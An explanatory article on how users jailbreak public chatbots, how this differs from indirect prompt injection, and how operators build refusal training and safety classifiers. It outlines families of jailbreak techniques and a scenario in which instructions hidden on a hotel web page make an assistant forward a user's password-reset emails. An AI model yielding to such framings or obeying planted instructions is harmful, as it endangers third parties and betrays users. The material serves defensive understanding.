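# Jailbreaking of public chatbots by their users, and how operators defend against it

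## How jailbreaking by a user differs from indirect prompt injection

Jailbreaking is prompting a chatbot to produce output that its operator forbids. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot, or sells access to the underlying model, and is responsible for what the model outputs. People often group jailbreaking with indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, an email or other content that the chatbot will read on somebody's behalf. Both attacks exploit the same weakness in how language models process text, but they differ in who attacks and who is harmed, so a defence against one may do very little against the other.

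### The model, its instructions and its refusals

A chatbot service runs on a large language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and generates a continuation piece by piece. When a user types a prompt, the service sends it to the model along with the conversation so far, then displays the continuation as the response. Some people reach the model through a website or an app. Businesses more often use an API, a programming interface that lets them send text to the model and build their own products, such as a translation tool or a help desk. Many services also connect the model to tools, other software it can call to search the web, open a file or send a message.

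A developer can steer the model with a system prompt, a block of plain-language instructions that the service puts before the user's text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of instructions to act as a helpful financial assistant and answer concisely. A system prompt may also limit the subjects the model discusses or list things it must not produce, and the developer can rewrite it in a minute.

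Refusal training goes deeper and takes longer. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a vast amount of internet writing, which gives the model many abilities, including some the developer does not want. People then write sample answers for it to imitate and compare pairs of its answers. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot's model further by rewarding answers that score well. Where the samples and comparisons favour declining a dangerous request, the model becomes much more likely to decline, but it mostly retains the knowledge needed to answer. NIST notes that attackers can target this training to try to restore the suppressed abilities. One reason they succeed is that the training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can understand.

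The model receives the system prompt, the conversation, the new prompt and any web page that the service has fetched as one run of text. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts begun in 2022, the developer Simon Willison (2025) explains why labels inside that text give so little protection. Software converts the text into a single list of integers, called tokens, which doesn't separate instructions from data. In 2023 he tried an online course's recommended fix of marking off the user's text with delimiters, and got past it without tampering with the delimiters. Security engineers know the flaw from SQL injection, where a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the visitor types a command of his own.

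The flaw can appear without an attacker. In 2024 Willison described a demonstration chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the character of a witty gerbil. The chatbot had searched the documentation of a program he had written for relevant passages, and the release notes there included a sample prompt asking for a gerbil.

### Four questions that separate the two attacks

| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
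|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A third party, who may have no account with the service |
| Who bears the harm | Other people, and the operator's reputation | Usually the user |
| Which rule breaks | The operator's limits on output | The user's own instructions, or what the user could reasonably expect of the assistant |
| Where the hostile text enters | The prompt | A web page, email or file that the model reads |

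NIST draws much the same contrast, based on what the attacker controls. A jailbreaker needs only query access, the ability to send prompts, while an attacker using indirect injection needs resource control, the ability to change something that the model will read later. The attackers' aims also differ. Jailbreaks belong in NIST's category of misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get round restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. NIST sorts indirect injections by whether they make a service unavailable, corrupt what it does for the user or leak private information.

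It is more debatable which of the two does more harm. In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) treated jailbreaking as much the lesser problem. He thought the most common result was a screenshot of a model saying something embarrassing. The worst was a model helping somebody commit a crime they could not have managed alone, and he did not think he had heard of a case. He was writing about the chatbots of March 2024. He argued partly that determined criminals have plenty of other sources, but that argument weakens as models become more helpful than those sources. He also says that his ranking depends on the product, because an injection can do little harm to an application with no private data and no tools. For an operator whose chatbot only produces text, jailbreaking is probably the larger worry.

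Jailbreaks vary widely in scope. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across most forbidden requests in a domain, so a person who has one can swap in a new question each time. The difference matters because serious misuse seldom depends on a single answer. Somebody attempting a long technical project needs dozens of answers, including answers to problems that come up only when a step fails, and with narrow jailbreaks they would have to find a new jailbreak for each. NIST also calls an attack transferable when it works on models other than the one where the attacker found it. People can therefore develop attacks on models with public weights and then try them on closed services.

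### Where the terms come from, and where they conflict

Willison coined "prompt injection" in September 2022 for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input. That definition doesn't require a third party. In one of his stock examples, the user of a translation app tells it to write like a pirate instead, and the model does. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, added the term "indirect" for instructions that reach the model through content an application retrieves.

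By 2024 people were using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Willison objected. He argued that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. He defined jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model itself. He doubted that people would adopt the distinction, but at least one teacher of the subject did. In a guide at Learn Prompting, that teacher credits a discussion that included Willison and Greshake with changing his mind.

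The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, defines three terms for attacks by a user. A direct prompting attack is any attack by the system's primary user. A direct prompt injection is a direct prompting attack in which the user's instructions join higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to get round restrictions on output. NIST previously used "direct prompt injection" more loosely. IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* summarises the earlier usage as covering any prompt with which a user makes the model do something unintended or unauthorised. Traces of that usage remain in the 2025 edition, which mostly uses "direct prompt injection" when discussing defences against direct prompting attacks in general. It also lists jailbreaking among the techniques a third party can use in an indirect injection.

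OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, part of the non-profit security foundation's list of top risks for developers, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP means the form that makes a model ignore its safety protocols altogether. But the entry's Japanese translation, *LLM01:2025 プロンプトインジェクション (Prompt Injection)*, says that safeguards in the system prompt and input handling help against injection, while preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms.

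The August 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten kept the broad definition of prompt injection, which covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, though it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting it hard, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if most attackers had not tried. Because the ranking combines jailbreaking by users with indirect prompt injection, operators cannot use it to decide which of the two to spend money on.

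The definitions differ even on ordinary cases. For example, a user might send a forbidden request straight to a model through an API, with no system prompt, and find a wording that works. For Willison, this is a jailbreak and not a prompt injection. In NIST's terms, it is a direct prompting attack and a jailbreak, but not a direct prompt injection, because the user's text was not combined with higher-trust instructions. OWASP would classify it as prompt injection. All three would count the pirate translation as prompt injection, although it breaks no safety rule. The phrase "direct prompt injection" therefore needs the most care, and is clearest when it means that a user's text overrides the instructions of the application around the model. A vendor's detection rate for "prompt injection" is likewise hard to interpret without knowing which attacks the vendor tested.

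### One assistant, two attacks

Suppose an operator runs an assistant that can browse the web and can read and send the user's email. A user asks for instructions for making a toxic gas, and the model refuses. He rewords the request, presents it as fiction and keeps trying, and after forty attempts in one evening the model writes the instructions. Nobody has touched his mailbox, and the people at risk are whoever he means to use the gas on. The evidence is all in a single account, where a series of attempts ends in a response that any competent reader would recognise as forbidden.

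Another user is planning a trip and asks the assistant to summarise a hotel's web page. Somebody has added instructions to the page, hidden from human visitors, for any assistant that reads it to find password-reset messages in the mailbox and forward them to an outside address. (Willison has used a similar email scenario since 2023.) The service adds the page to the model's input, and the model forwards the messages, then writes a good summary of the hotel. The user's prompt and the response on her screen are both harmless. The damage is done by a tool call that forwards email, which she might well request herself on another day.

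### Which defence helps in which case

Refusal training applies to the man who wants the gas, because it taught the model to decline requests like his. It does little to protect the traveller, because forwarding mail is normally allowed and the only thing wrong with the instruction is who gave it. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions from the wrong source, but that is a different training goal. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the company had used training to reward its browsing agent for ignoring malicious instructions. In the same statement, which Willison quotes, he called prompt injection an unsolved security problem.

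A classifier on responses, a separate model that scores the output for forbidden content, has a similar bias. It can recognise instructions for a toxic gas however the user obtained them, unless he also got the model to disguise its answer. In the traveller's case, the output is a hotel summary, which contains no forbidden content. Willison warned buyers about products sold as prompt injection detectors but trained on jailbreaks. Such a product may stop a sentimental role-play that asks for a weapon recipe but let through a plain request to forward the latest sales figures, which is hostile only because of the application's context. Classifiers can miss jailbreaks too. NIST notes that attackers can also target the classifier, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

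Logging by account works against jailbreakers because most of them have to keep trying, and even failed attempts leave a record that an operator can find. In an indirect injection, the victim's log looks ordinary, as the traveller's does, showing a customer asking about a hotel. For injections, it is more useful to track the hostile text or its source across accounts. If one page sets off odd tool calls for many users, an operator that can see all its traffic can notice the pattern. Willison counted that central view as a real advantage for OpenAI, though it doesn't protect the first victims.

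Operators rely on the log to decide which accounts to ban, so bans have the same limits as logging. A banned jailbreaker loses access, and NIST suggests that identity checks can make bans more effective. In an indirect injection, banning the traveller would punish the victim without affecting the attacker, who may not have an account. The nearest equivalent is to block the page that contains the injection.

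Limiting tool permissions helps mainly against indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaking by users. If the assistant had been unable to send mail, the traveller would have kept her passwords, but the user would still have got the gas instructions, because that harm consists entirely of text. In October 2025, Meta turned the idea into a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. The travel assistant has all three. Willison liked the rule but objected that an agent with the first and third can still do damage, and Meta changed the label on its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Permissions also matter for some direct attacks, since NIST includes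 attacks in which users manipulate an agent's tools to reach the systems behind it.

Separating data from instructions would solve indirect prompt injection if it could be done reliably. It would not stop jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker's text arrives where a user's instructions belong. Present methods are partial. NIST lists wrapping user input in tags and adding instructions to treat it with care, which are similar to the delimiters that Willison defeated. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advised in 2026 assuming that the boundary will eventually fail and restricting what the model may do when it does.

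Filters and training against either kind of attack tend to fail when people keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper summarised by Willison, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its 14 researchers included some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Attackers' success rates against most of the defences were near zero in the original reports. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and human participants in a prize competition beat them all.

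That seems to be a bigger problem for defending against injection than against jailbreaking. Someone preparing an injection can test it on his own mailbox, where no forbidden content ever appears, and then needs only one success against a valuable target. A jailbreaker can do some of the work on an open model first, but he usually tests on the operator's own system, where each failure adds to the logs. Willison often says that 99% is a failing grade in application security. That standard is probably too strict for jailbreaks, at least when the operator reads the logs.

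### Cases that sit between the two

Many users who try a jailbreak prompt copied it from someone else. They are still the attackers, because they know what the prompt is for and want the result. The copying even helps the operator a little, since the same wording will turn up in many accounts. But a user who pastes in a free writing template without knowing that it conceals an instruction to leak the conversation is a victim, even though he entered the hostile text himself.

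The reverse also happens. In May 2023 Willison described a web page for visitors who wanted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to return to its Sydney persona, which Microsoft had been trying to suppress. Bing could run in a browser sidebar that read whatever page the user had open, and this page contained disguised instructions. This was an indirect injection by its route of entry but a jailbreak in every other respect, because visitors who opened the page on purpose wanted the behaviour that Microsoft was trying to prevent. When the four questions give different answers, the user's intent is the best guide, because it determines whether an operator that logs or bans the user has the right person.

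A user who overrides the instructions of a business that built on another company's model is harder to classify, because both companies set rules. If the pirate translation happens on a translation firm's website, the user has defied the firm's system prompt but hasn't broken the model company's policy, so the model company can ignore it. The firm runs a public chatbot and is responsible for it, so for the firm this is a jailbreak, though a trivial one unless the application can reach confidential data or take actions. If the same user gets weapon instructions out of the translation tool, he has broken both companies' rules. But the model company may find only the firm's API account in its logs, and banning that account would cut off the firm and all its customers. The two companies need a way to tell each other which user was responsible.

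System prompts can also contain safety rules. Willison gives the example of DALL-E 3, the image generator inside ChatGPT, for which OpenAI wrote various restrictions into the prompt. A user who gets past those restrictions is using prompt injection to achieve a jailbreak.

### The operator's layers of defence

An operator who takes jailbreaking seriously combines the model's refusals with other defenses. The operator first writes rules, because a prohibition has to be put into words before anyone can train or test against it. Refusal training then teaches the model to follow the rules. The operator also adds safety classifiers, which score text for forbidden content. An exchange classifier scores the response in light of the prompt, while the model is still generating the response. Running an accurate classifier on every message is expensive, so an operator may use a cascade, in which a cheap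 classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Someone also has to choose the score at which a classifier flags an exchange and decide what happens next.

Red teaming, in which the operator pays or invites people to break the service, finds faults before other users do. Offline monitoring, in which the operator analyses stored conversations, can reveal patterns that no single exchange shows and give grounds for a ban. When a jailbreak still succeeds, the operator has to learn of it, fix the weakness and check that the fix works. NIST's recommendations likewise run from training through evaluation to monitoring after release, and NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's weaknesses only at one moment.

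## Who tries to jailbreak public chatbots, and how

People who try to jailbreak public chatbots include curious users, users annoyed by a refusal, hobbyists who publish what works, researchers, criminals and groups working for governments. Most are probably ordinary users, but there are no good figures on the proportions. Operators' logs record what people typed but not why, and people with something to hide have little reason to answer a survey.

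### Who tries, and why

The best evidence on ordinary users comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a mid-2024 survey of 906 adults in Britain who used a chatbot at least weekly. Respondents said whether the chatbot had ever refused a task and, if it had, whether they had then tried to get the output anyway. Of the 351 who had met a refusal, 114 had tried once and 117 several times. Together they were about a quarter of the sample and two-thirds of those refused, so trying again seems to be a normal reaction to a refusal.

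Respondents gave three motives about equally often: having fun, testing the chatbot's limits and wanting a particular piece of information. The finer breakdown is unreliable because the numbers of people giving one, two or three motives add up to more than the number who had tried jailbreaking. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene. Another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Both count as jailbreakers in the survey, but an operator should probably treat the second case as a mistaken refusal. Men and self-described experts were overrepresented among those who had tried, but a regression on such traits could not predict who would, so a user's profile is little help in identifying jailbreakers.

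Hobbyists are easier to study because they publish. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions and asked each for further names. The interviewees included professors, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were motivated by curiosity and fun, and some also worried about the harm that chatbots might do. They borrowed freely from one another and were careful to give credit. All of them denied wanting to do harm, though Inie and colleagues concede that nobody was likely to confess a crime to an interviewer. The sample also left out people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves.

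A few hobbyists do most of the sustained work on jailbreaks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts that people had shared on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets during ChatGPT's first year. They found 803 accounts that had shared a jailbreak, 632 of them only once. Just 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The most prolific refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, quickly moving them to new models. An operator has reason to follow such people closely, since many others will copy what they publish.

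Researchers have more skill and usually report what they find. They include academics, bounty hunters paid by operators, and government teams. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described two years of such work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with most of the leading developers. A researcher's attempts can look just like a serious attack in a log.

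The evidence on criminals is much weaker. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber-criminals “Jailbreak” AI Chatbots For Malicious Ends*, the security company SlashNext found that most chatbots advertised to criminals were only front ends to jailbroken public ones. SlashNext has products to sell, and the article gives no count. If the claim is right, one account at the operator may carry requests from many criminals who have no account of their own. The best-known case involving a state-backed group is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in 2025. It shows that such groups try to jailbreak chatbots, but not how often, because operators can report only the attempts they catch.

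### What people publish and what they send

Of the 15,140 prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, platform users had labeled 1,405 as jailbreaks. These averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of other prompts. Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 clusters, which they call "communities". Most clusters were small and faded within weeks. The larger ones lasted about seven months on average and spread across several platforms, typically starting on Reddit or Discord and reaching the websites 23 days later. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people sharing it had asked others to keep it off public sites. An operator that watches only public sites may therefore learn of a prompt months late.

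The researchers also tested 55 of the prompts on six models, with 390 forbidden questions. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, the prompts worked 69% of the time on average. Five of them worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the success rate of most prompts to below 10%. Slightly rewording the strongest ones restored much of their success, so the update had apparently dealt with particular wordings more than with the underlying weakness.

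Those success rates are now out of date. A newer study, *PrompTrend* (2025), found that 43% of jailbreaks first appeared on Discord and that the prompts in circulation rarely worked. Attempts succeeded 2.8% of the time with prompts from Discord, 2.1% with those from Reddit and 1.3% with those from GitHub, a site for sharing code. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the gap between their success rates doesn't measure how much defences improved.

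Published prompts also change quickly enough to make a fixed defence less effective. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They reconstructed part of their data by sampling prompts according to their votes on a jailbreak website, so that part reflects popularity among enthusiasts better than actual traffic.

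To study actual traffic, researchers have mostly relied on two public logs of about a million conversations each. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) released one of them, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, which contains conversations from a free website where anyone could talk to 25 models without registering. They ran OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier, on every message. It flagged at least one message in about 5% of conversations, and 62% of those conversations involved sexual content. Of 7,304 conversations with GPT-4, 368 contained a flagged user message and 109 a flagged response. Of 29,971 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, a small model that Meta had trained to refuse many requests, 831 contained a flagged user message and 53 a flagged response.

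Zheng and colleagues call a flagged user message an attempt and a flagged response a success. Both labels are imprecise. An open request for erotica counts as an attempt even if the user tried no trick. A polite request for help with a weapon might not count, because the flagging tool's categories were sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. The researchers also found that the tool had missed many potentially harmful conversations.

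*WildChat* (2024) comes closer to counting jailbreaks themselves. It offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and traced seven well-known jailbreak prompts through the log. Between 45 and 531 users sent each prompt, and success rates ranged from 16% to 71%. Even the most popular prompt was used by only about 0.25% of the 204,736 IP addresses in the log. Sexual content again dominated, making up 88.5% of users' toxic messages. People who choose a free, publicly recorded service may differ considerably from an operator's own customers, and someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid it.

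Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined both logs with four other collections, two of them from hacking events, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, range of vocabulary and predictability, and found hardly any difference. They conclude that human attackers have reached a practical limit, and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken. But they counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt when a classifier scored the user's language as toxic, so careful attackers, who write politely or disguise their requests, were counted as ordinary users. Their conclusion is probably right for crude attempts, which may well be most of them, but the study provides very little evidence about skilled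 attackers.

The share of prompts counted as jailbreaks depends on the definition. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) used 158 conversations from a platform where medical students practise on simulated patients. Two annotators labelled each of the 2,302 prompts. They counted a prompt as a jailbreak if the student was becoming unprofessional, irrelevant or unethical while steering the chatbot off its task, which includes a lot of behaviour that a general chatbot would allow. The reported scores imply that 61 of the 281 prompts (22%) in the 11 conversations held back for testing were labelled jailbreaks. The classifier that caught the most found 52 of the 61 and wrongly flagged 22 other prompts. The conversations came from the platform's initial evaluation, so the share might be quite different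 in normal teaching.

The quarter of British users, the 5% of conversations on the LMSYS site and the 22% of students' prompts are not estimates of one rate, because they count different units and each study defines a jailbreak differently. An operator that wants to know its own rate has to define the term and label a sample of its own traffic.

### Families of prompts

**False framing** is the most familiar kind of jailbreak. The user invents a situation in which the forbidden answer would seem proper, for example by giving the model a character to play, setting the request in a story or claiming a profession that needs the information. Many of the large clusters of prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection use false framing, often combining several of these devices in one prompt. In *Automating Deception* (2025), a small OpenAI model gave advice on burglary to a user who claimed to work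 in law enforcement, while an older Claude model refused a supposed criminologist who asked about petty theft. Operators have trouble with these prompts because real novelists and police analysts ask similar things. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary role-playing prompts, which makes them hard to tell apart by subject alone.

In **gradual persuasion**, the user starts with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden request over many turns, so that each step looks small. *Automating Deception* tested seven models, including GPT-5, and found that attacks on the OpenAI models succeeded significantly more often on average when the model was given the earlier conversation. A defence that scores each message separately will miss some of these attacks.

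**Disguised language** hides the meaning of the request, the response or both. The user may write in a language that the developer's safety training barely covered, use a code or replace sensitive words with innocent ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by having the model disguise its answers. Some of those answers made sense only alongside the prompt, which the classifier that checked responses did not receive.

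In a **split request**, the user scatters pieces of a question through a longer, harmless text and has the model put them together, so the prompt classifier receives only fragments. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the response reassembled the pieces. Attackers therefore commonly combined splitting with disguise.

In **automated search**, a program instead of a person writes variants of a prompt, tries them on the target and improves the ones that come closest to working. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites one such program that succeeded more than 90% of the time against models of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation, even from weak starting prompts. Piet and colleagues left optimisation-based attacks out of their 2025 study because they were less common than handwritten ones, costly and required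 expertise. That reason is weakening, since a person needs much less skill once a model can do the persuading. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could talk other models into harmful output. Each attacking model had ten turns, and all but one got its most harmful result before the tenth.

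### Why the prompts work

In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks that researchers still cite, including in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and give answers that people like, but also to refuse some requests. These aims usually agree. A jailbreak makes them conflict by creating a situation in which refusing would break character, disobey an instruction or contradict what the model has already written. False framing and gradual persuasion seem to work mainly this way.

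The other cause is that refusal training covers a narrow range of requests. A model may answer a request in a language, code or format that it can read but that the developer's examples of refusal never included. This explains much of the success of disguised and split requests. Automated search works by finding whichever of these weaknesses a model has.

Both causes may have the same effect inside the model. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, under different types of jailbreak. The researchers used these to derive a correction for one type, which also stopped jailbreaks of other types. In most of the models they examined, effective jailbreaks weakened an internal signal of how harmful the prompt was. This is encouraging for a general defence, but defences that read the same activations may be less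 effective if a jailbreak can weaken the signal they depend on.

It is harder to say whether the two causes still fit current models, but Davies's figures from December 2025 suggest that the one about coverage does. His team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model was equally capable in both cases, so capability can't explain the difference. Davies attributes it to the developer's targeted investment in a narrow set of requests. Similarly, in data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Davies said he had not yet seen evidence that improvement came mainly from smarter models recognising what was going on and refusing, as people had hoped. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*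 cites a finding that stronger models can be more susceptible to persuasion than weaker ones, which gives some later support to the other cause, competing objectives.

Wei and colleagues' account needs extending because it explains failures of the model's own training, whereas an attacker on a well-defended service now has to get past separate classifiers as well. The second cause applies to those classifiers fairly easily, since they also have gaps in coverage, as the disguised answers in Cunningham and colleagues' work show. The theory also has a weakness that newer data won't fix. Almost any successful jailbreak can be attributed to one cause or the other after the fact, so the two causes are a good guide to where an operator should look for trouble but a poor way to predict which prompt will work.

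### What a jailbreak costs the attacker

A jailbreak that gets past the defences may also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They told the model to reason through each problem before choosing an answer. The model scored 74.2% without an attack, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request into segments and disguised the output.

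Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left the model only a little better than chance, while the second left it with about half of its original advantage over chance. Presumably the model makes more mistakes because it has to piece the question together and encode its answer while also working on the science.

This loss protects against somebody who wants a long technical procedure, where one wrong step can ruin the result and an amateur may not notice the mistake. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* acknowledges that not all the harmful output obtained in the study could be verified. A success rate that measures only whether the model complied will therefore overstate what attackers gain. Shen and colleagues were somewhat stricter, counting a response only if it answered the question.

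Jailbreaks make a model's answers worse on average, but defenders worry that the loss varies too much between attacks to serve as another layer of defence. Two attacks of the same general type differed by almost 17 points, and attackers can try many and keep the one that does the least damage. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to find attacks that preserve more of the model's ability and still get past the defences. Their two examples can't show how small the loss might become, and a prompt that relies on a false story, with nothing to encode or reassemble, may reduce the model's ability very little. Models are also improving, so an attack that halves the advantage a much stronger model provides could still leave the attacker with more help than an older model gave without defences.

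## Turning written rules into a classifier that reads the conversation

Before a classifier can detect forbidden content, someone has to define that content in ordinary language, decide where the difficult cases fall and turn the definition into thousands of labelled examples. The operator also has to choose whether the classifier reads the prompt, the response or both.

### Rules for requests that serve both attack and defence

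Rules for cybersecurity are hard to write because defenders need many of the skills that attackers use. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a four-category list of the activities that it trains its classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Two examples from the list | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing ransomware; sabotaging physical systems such as power or water | Block everything |
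| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it); developing exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw | Block, until Anthropic can restrict access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing flaws that someone has already identified; managing security patches | Allow |

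Some prohibited activities have honest uses. Security staff regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic prohibits help with it because such help benefits attackers far more than defenders.

The high-risk category is harder to handle because it includes the daily work of security professionals. A tester hired by a bank to break into its network needs the same help as a thief, and may ask for it in the same words. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that receives only text can't check either, and a thief can claim to be a tester. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for now, including requests from honest testers.

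A request can also change category while its wording stays the same. Anthropic wants to let Fable 5 find software flaws only if other widely available models can find them too. As those models improve, some requests should move from high-risk to low-risk, so someone has to keep revising the rules. A small difference in purpose can also change the category. Anthropic lists working out how captured malware operates as benign and debugging malware as prohibited, although both requests might include the same code.

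Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk category as a safety margin, so that fewer high-risk requests get through. The list also includes subjects that these classifiers should ignore, such as cheating in games and scams without malware. Separate classifiers block some of those. Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful, such as getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which the company publishes anyway.

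Operators build their strongest classifiers for a few grave domains and leave most other rules to refusal training and lighter checks, partly because the possible harm in those few domains is so large. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a universal jailbreak could help a non-expert do enormous harm. Preventing one justifies spending a lot of money and mistakenly refusing some requests, which would be hard to justify for a rule against crude jokes.

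Accuracy is another reason. Their classifiers for chemical weapons wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but 26% of those in the much harder GPQA. Each domain an operator adds has its own difficult but legitimate questions that can be wrongly flagged, and needs its own examples and red teaming.

### From a constitution to a trained classifier

Sharma and colleagues published the fullest account of how an operator can turn written rules into a working classifier. Anthropic has since replaced the system they described, but the new one uses the same kind of training data.

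The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden part covered acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, along with ways to evade controls on buying chemicals. The permitted part was much longer and included school laboratory work, cleaning products and the chemistry of cooking. It also included crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons content. Some entries used words from the forbidden list in innocent senses, such as purifying natural gas or scaling up agriculture, presumably so that the classifier would not react to certain words alone.

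The permitted list improves security as well as convenience. The researchers report that including examples based on it improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%. This is probably because an operator can tolerate only so many false positives. If a classifier confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry, the operator has to make it less sensitive to stay within that limit, and more attacks get through.

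The researchers then generated training examples with a "helpful-only" language model, one trained to answer without refusing. It wrote prompts in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removed accidental refusals, since a refusal labelled as harmful would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful. With this method, the researchers did not have to find real conversations about chemical weapons, and they could generate a new set of examples whenever the rules changed. They also added harmless conversations from outside contractors.

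The researchers then augmented the examples, altering them in ways that preserved their meaning and label. They translated and paraphrased them, changed the system prompts, wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, and combined several of these changes. Classifiers trained on more kinds of alteration generally caught more attacks. In an earlier version, the researchers also had a model invent new attacks. They left these out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples produced in the process were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

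The researchers then built one classifier for prompts and another for responses by fine-tuning existing language models, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. Both classifiers worked best when they started from a model that had only learned to predict text. A model already trained as a chatbot did worse, probably because its earlier training covered a broader range of harms. It might flag every discussion of explosives as dangerous, for instance, even though this constitution covered only chemical weapons.

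Each classifier produces a score, so someone still had to decide how high a score should trigger a flag. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without flagging too many harmless prompts. In multi-turn conversations from WildChat, for example, they allowed at most half a percentage point more false positives than the model had without classifiers. They also used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Ordinary conversations are the more important test because they make up nearly all of an operator's traffic, so even a small error rate will affect many customers.

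An early prototype without strict limits of this kind refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. It was useful for research, but that refusal rate made it impossible to sell. The later classifiers for chemical weapons were much more practical. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of a set of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% without them. They increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The last figure is a rough estimate because it represents only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

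### Stopping a response midway

Most chatbots stream their responses, displaying the text as the model writes it. If a classifier had to wait for the whole response, the user would have to wait too. Sharma and colleagues therefore built their response classifier to give a score at every token, estimating whether the complete response would be harmful. When a score passes the threshold, the service stops the response, but the user may already have read part of it.

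This makes training awkward, because the label applies to the whole response while the opening of a dangerous response may be quite innocent. The researchers dealt with it by changing, during training, the number that they compared with the label. If *s* is the score at token *t*, that number was

*p*(*t*) = (1 − ω) · *s*(*t*) + ω · max[*s*(1), …, *s*(*t*)]

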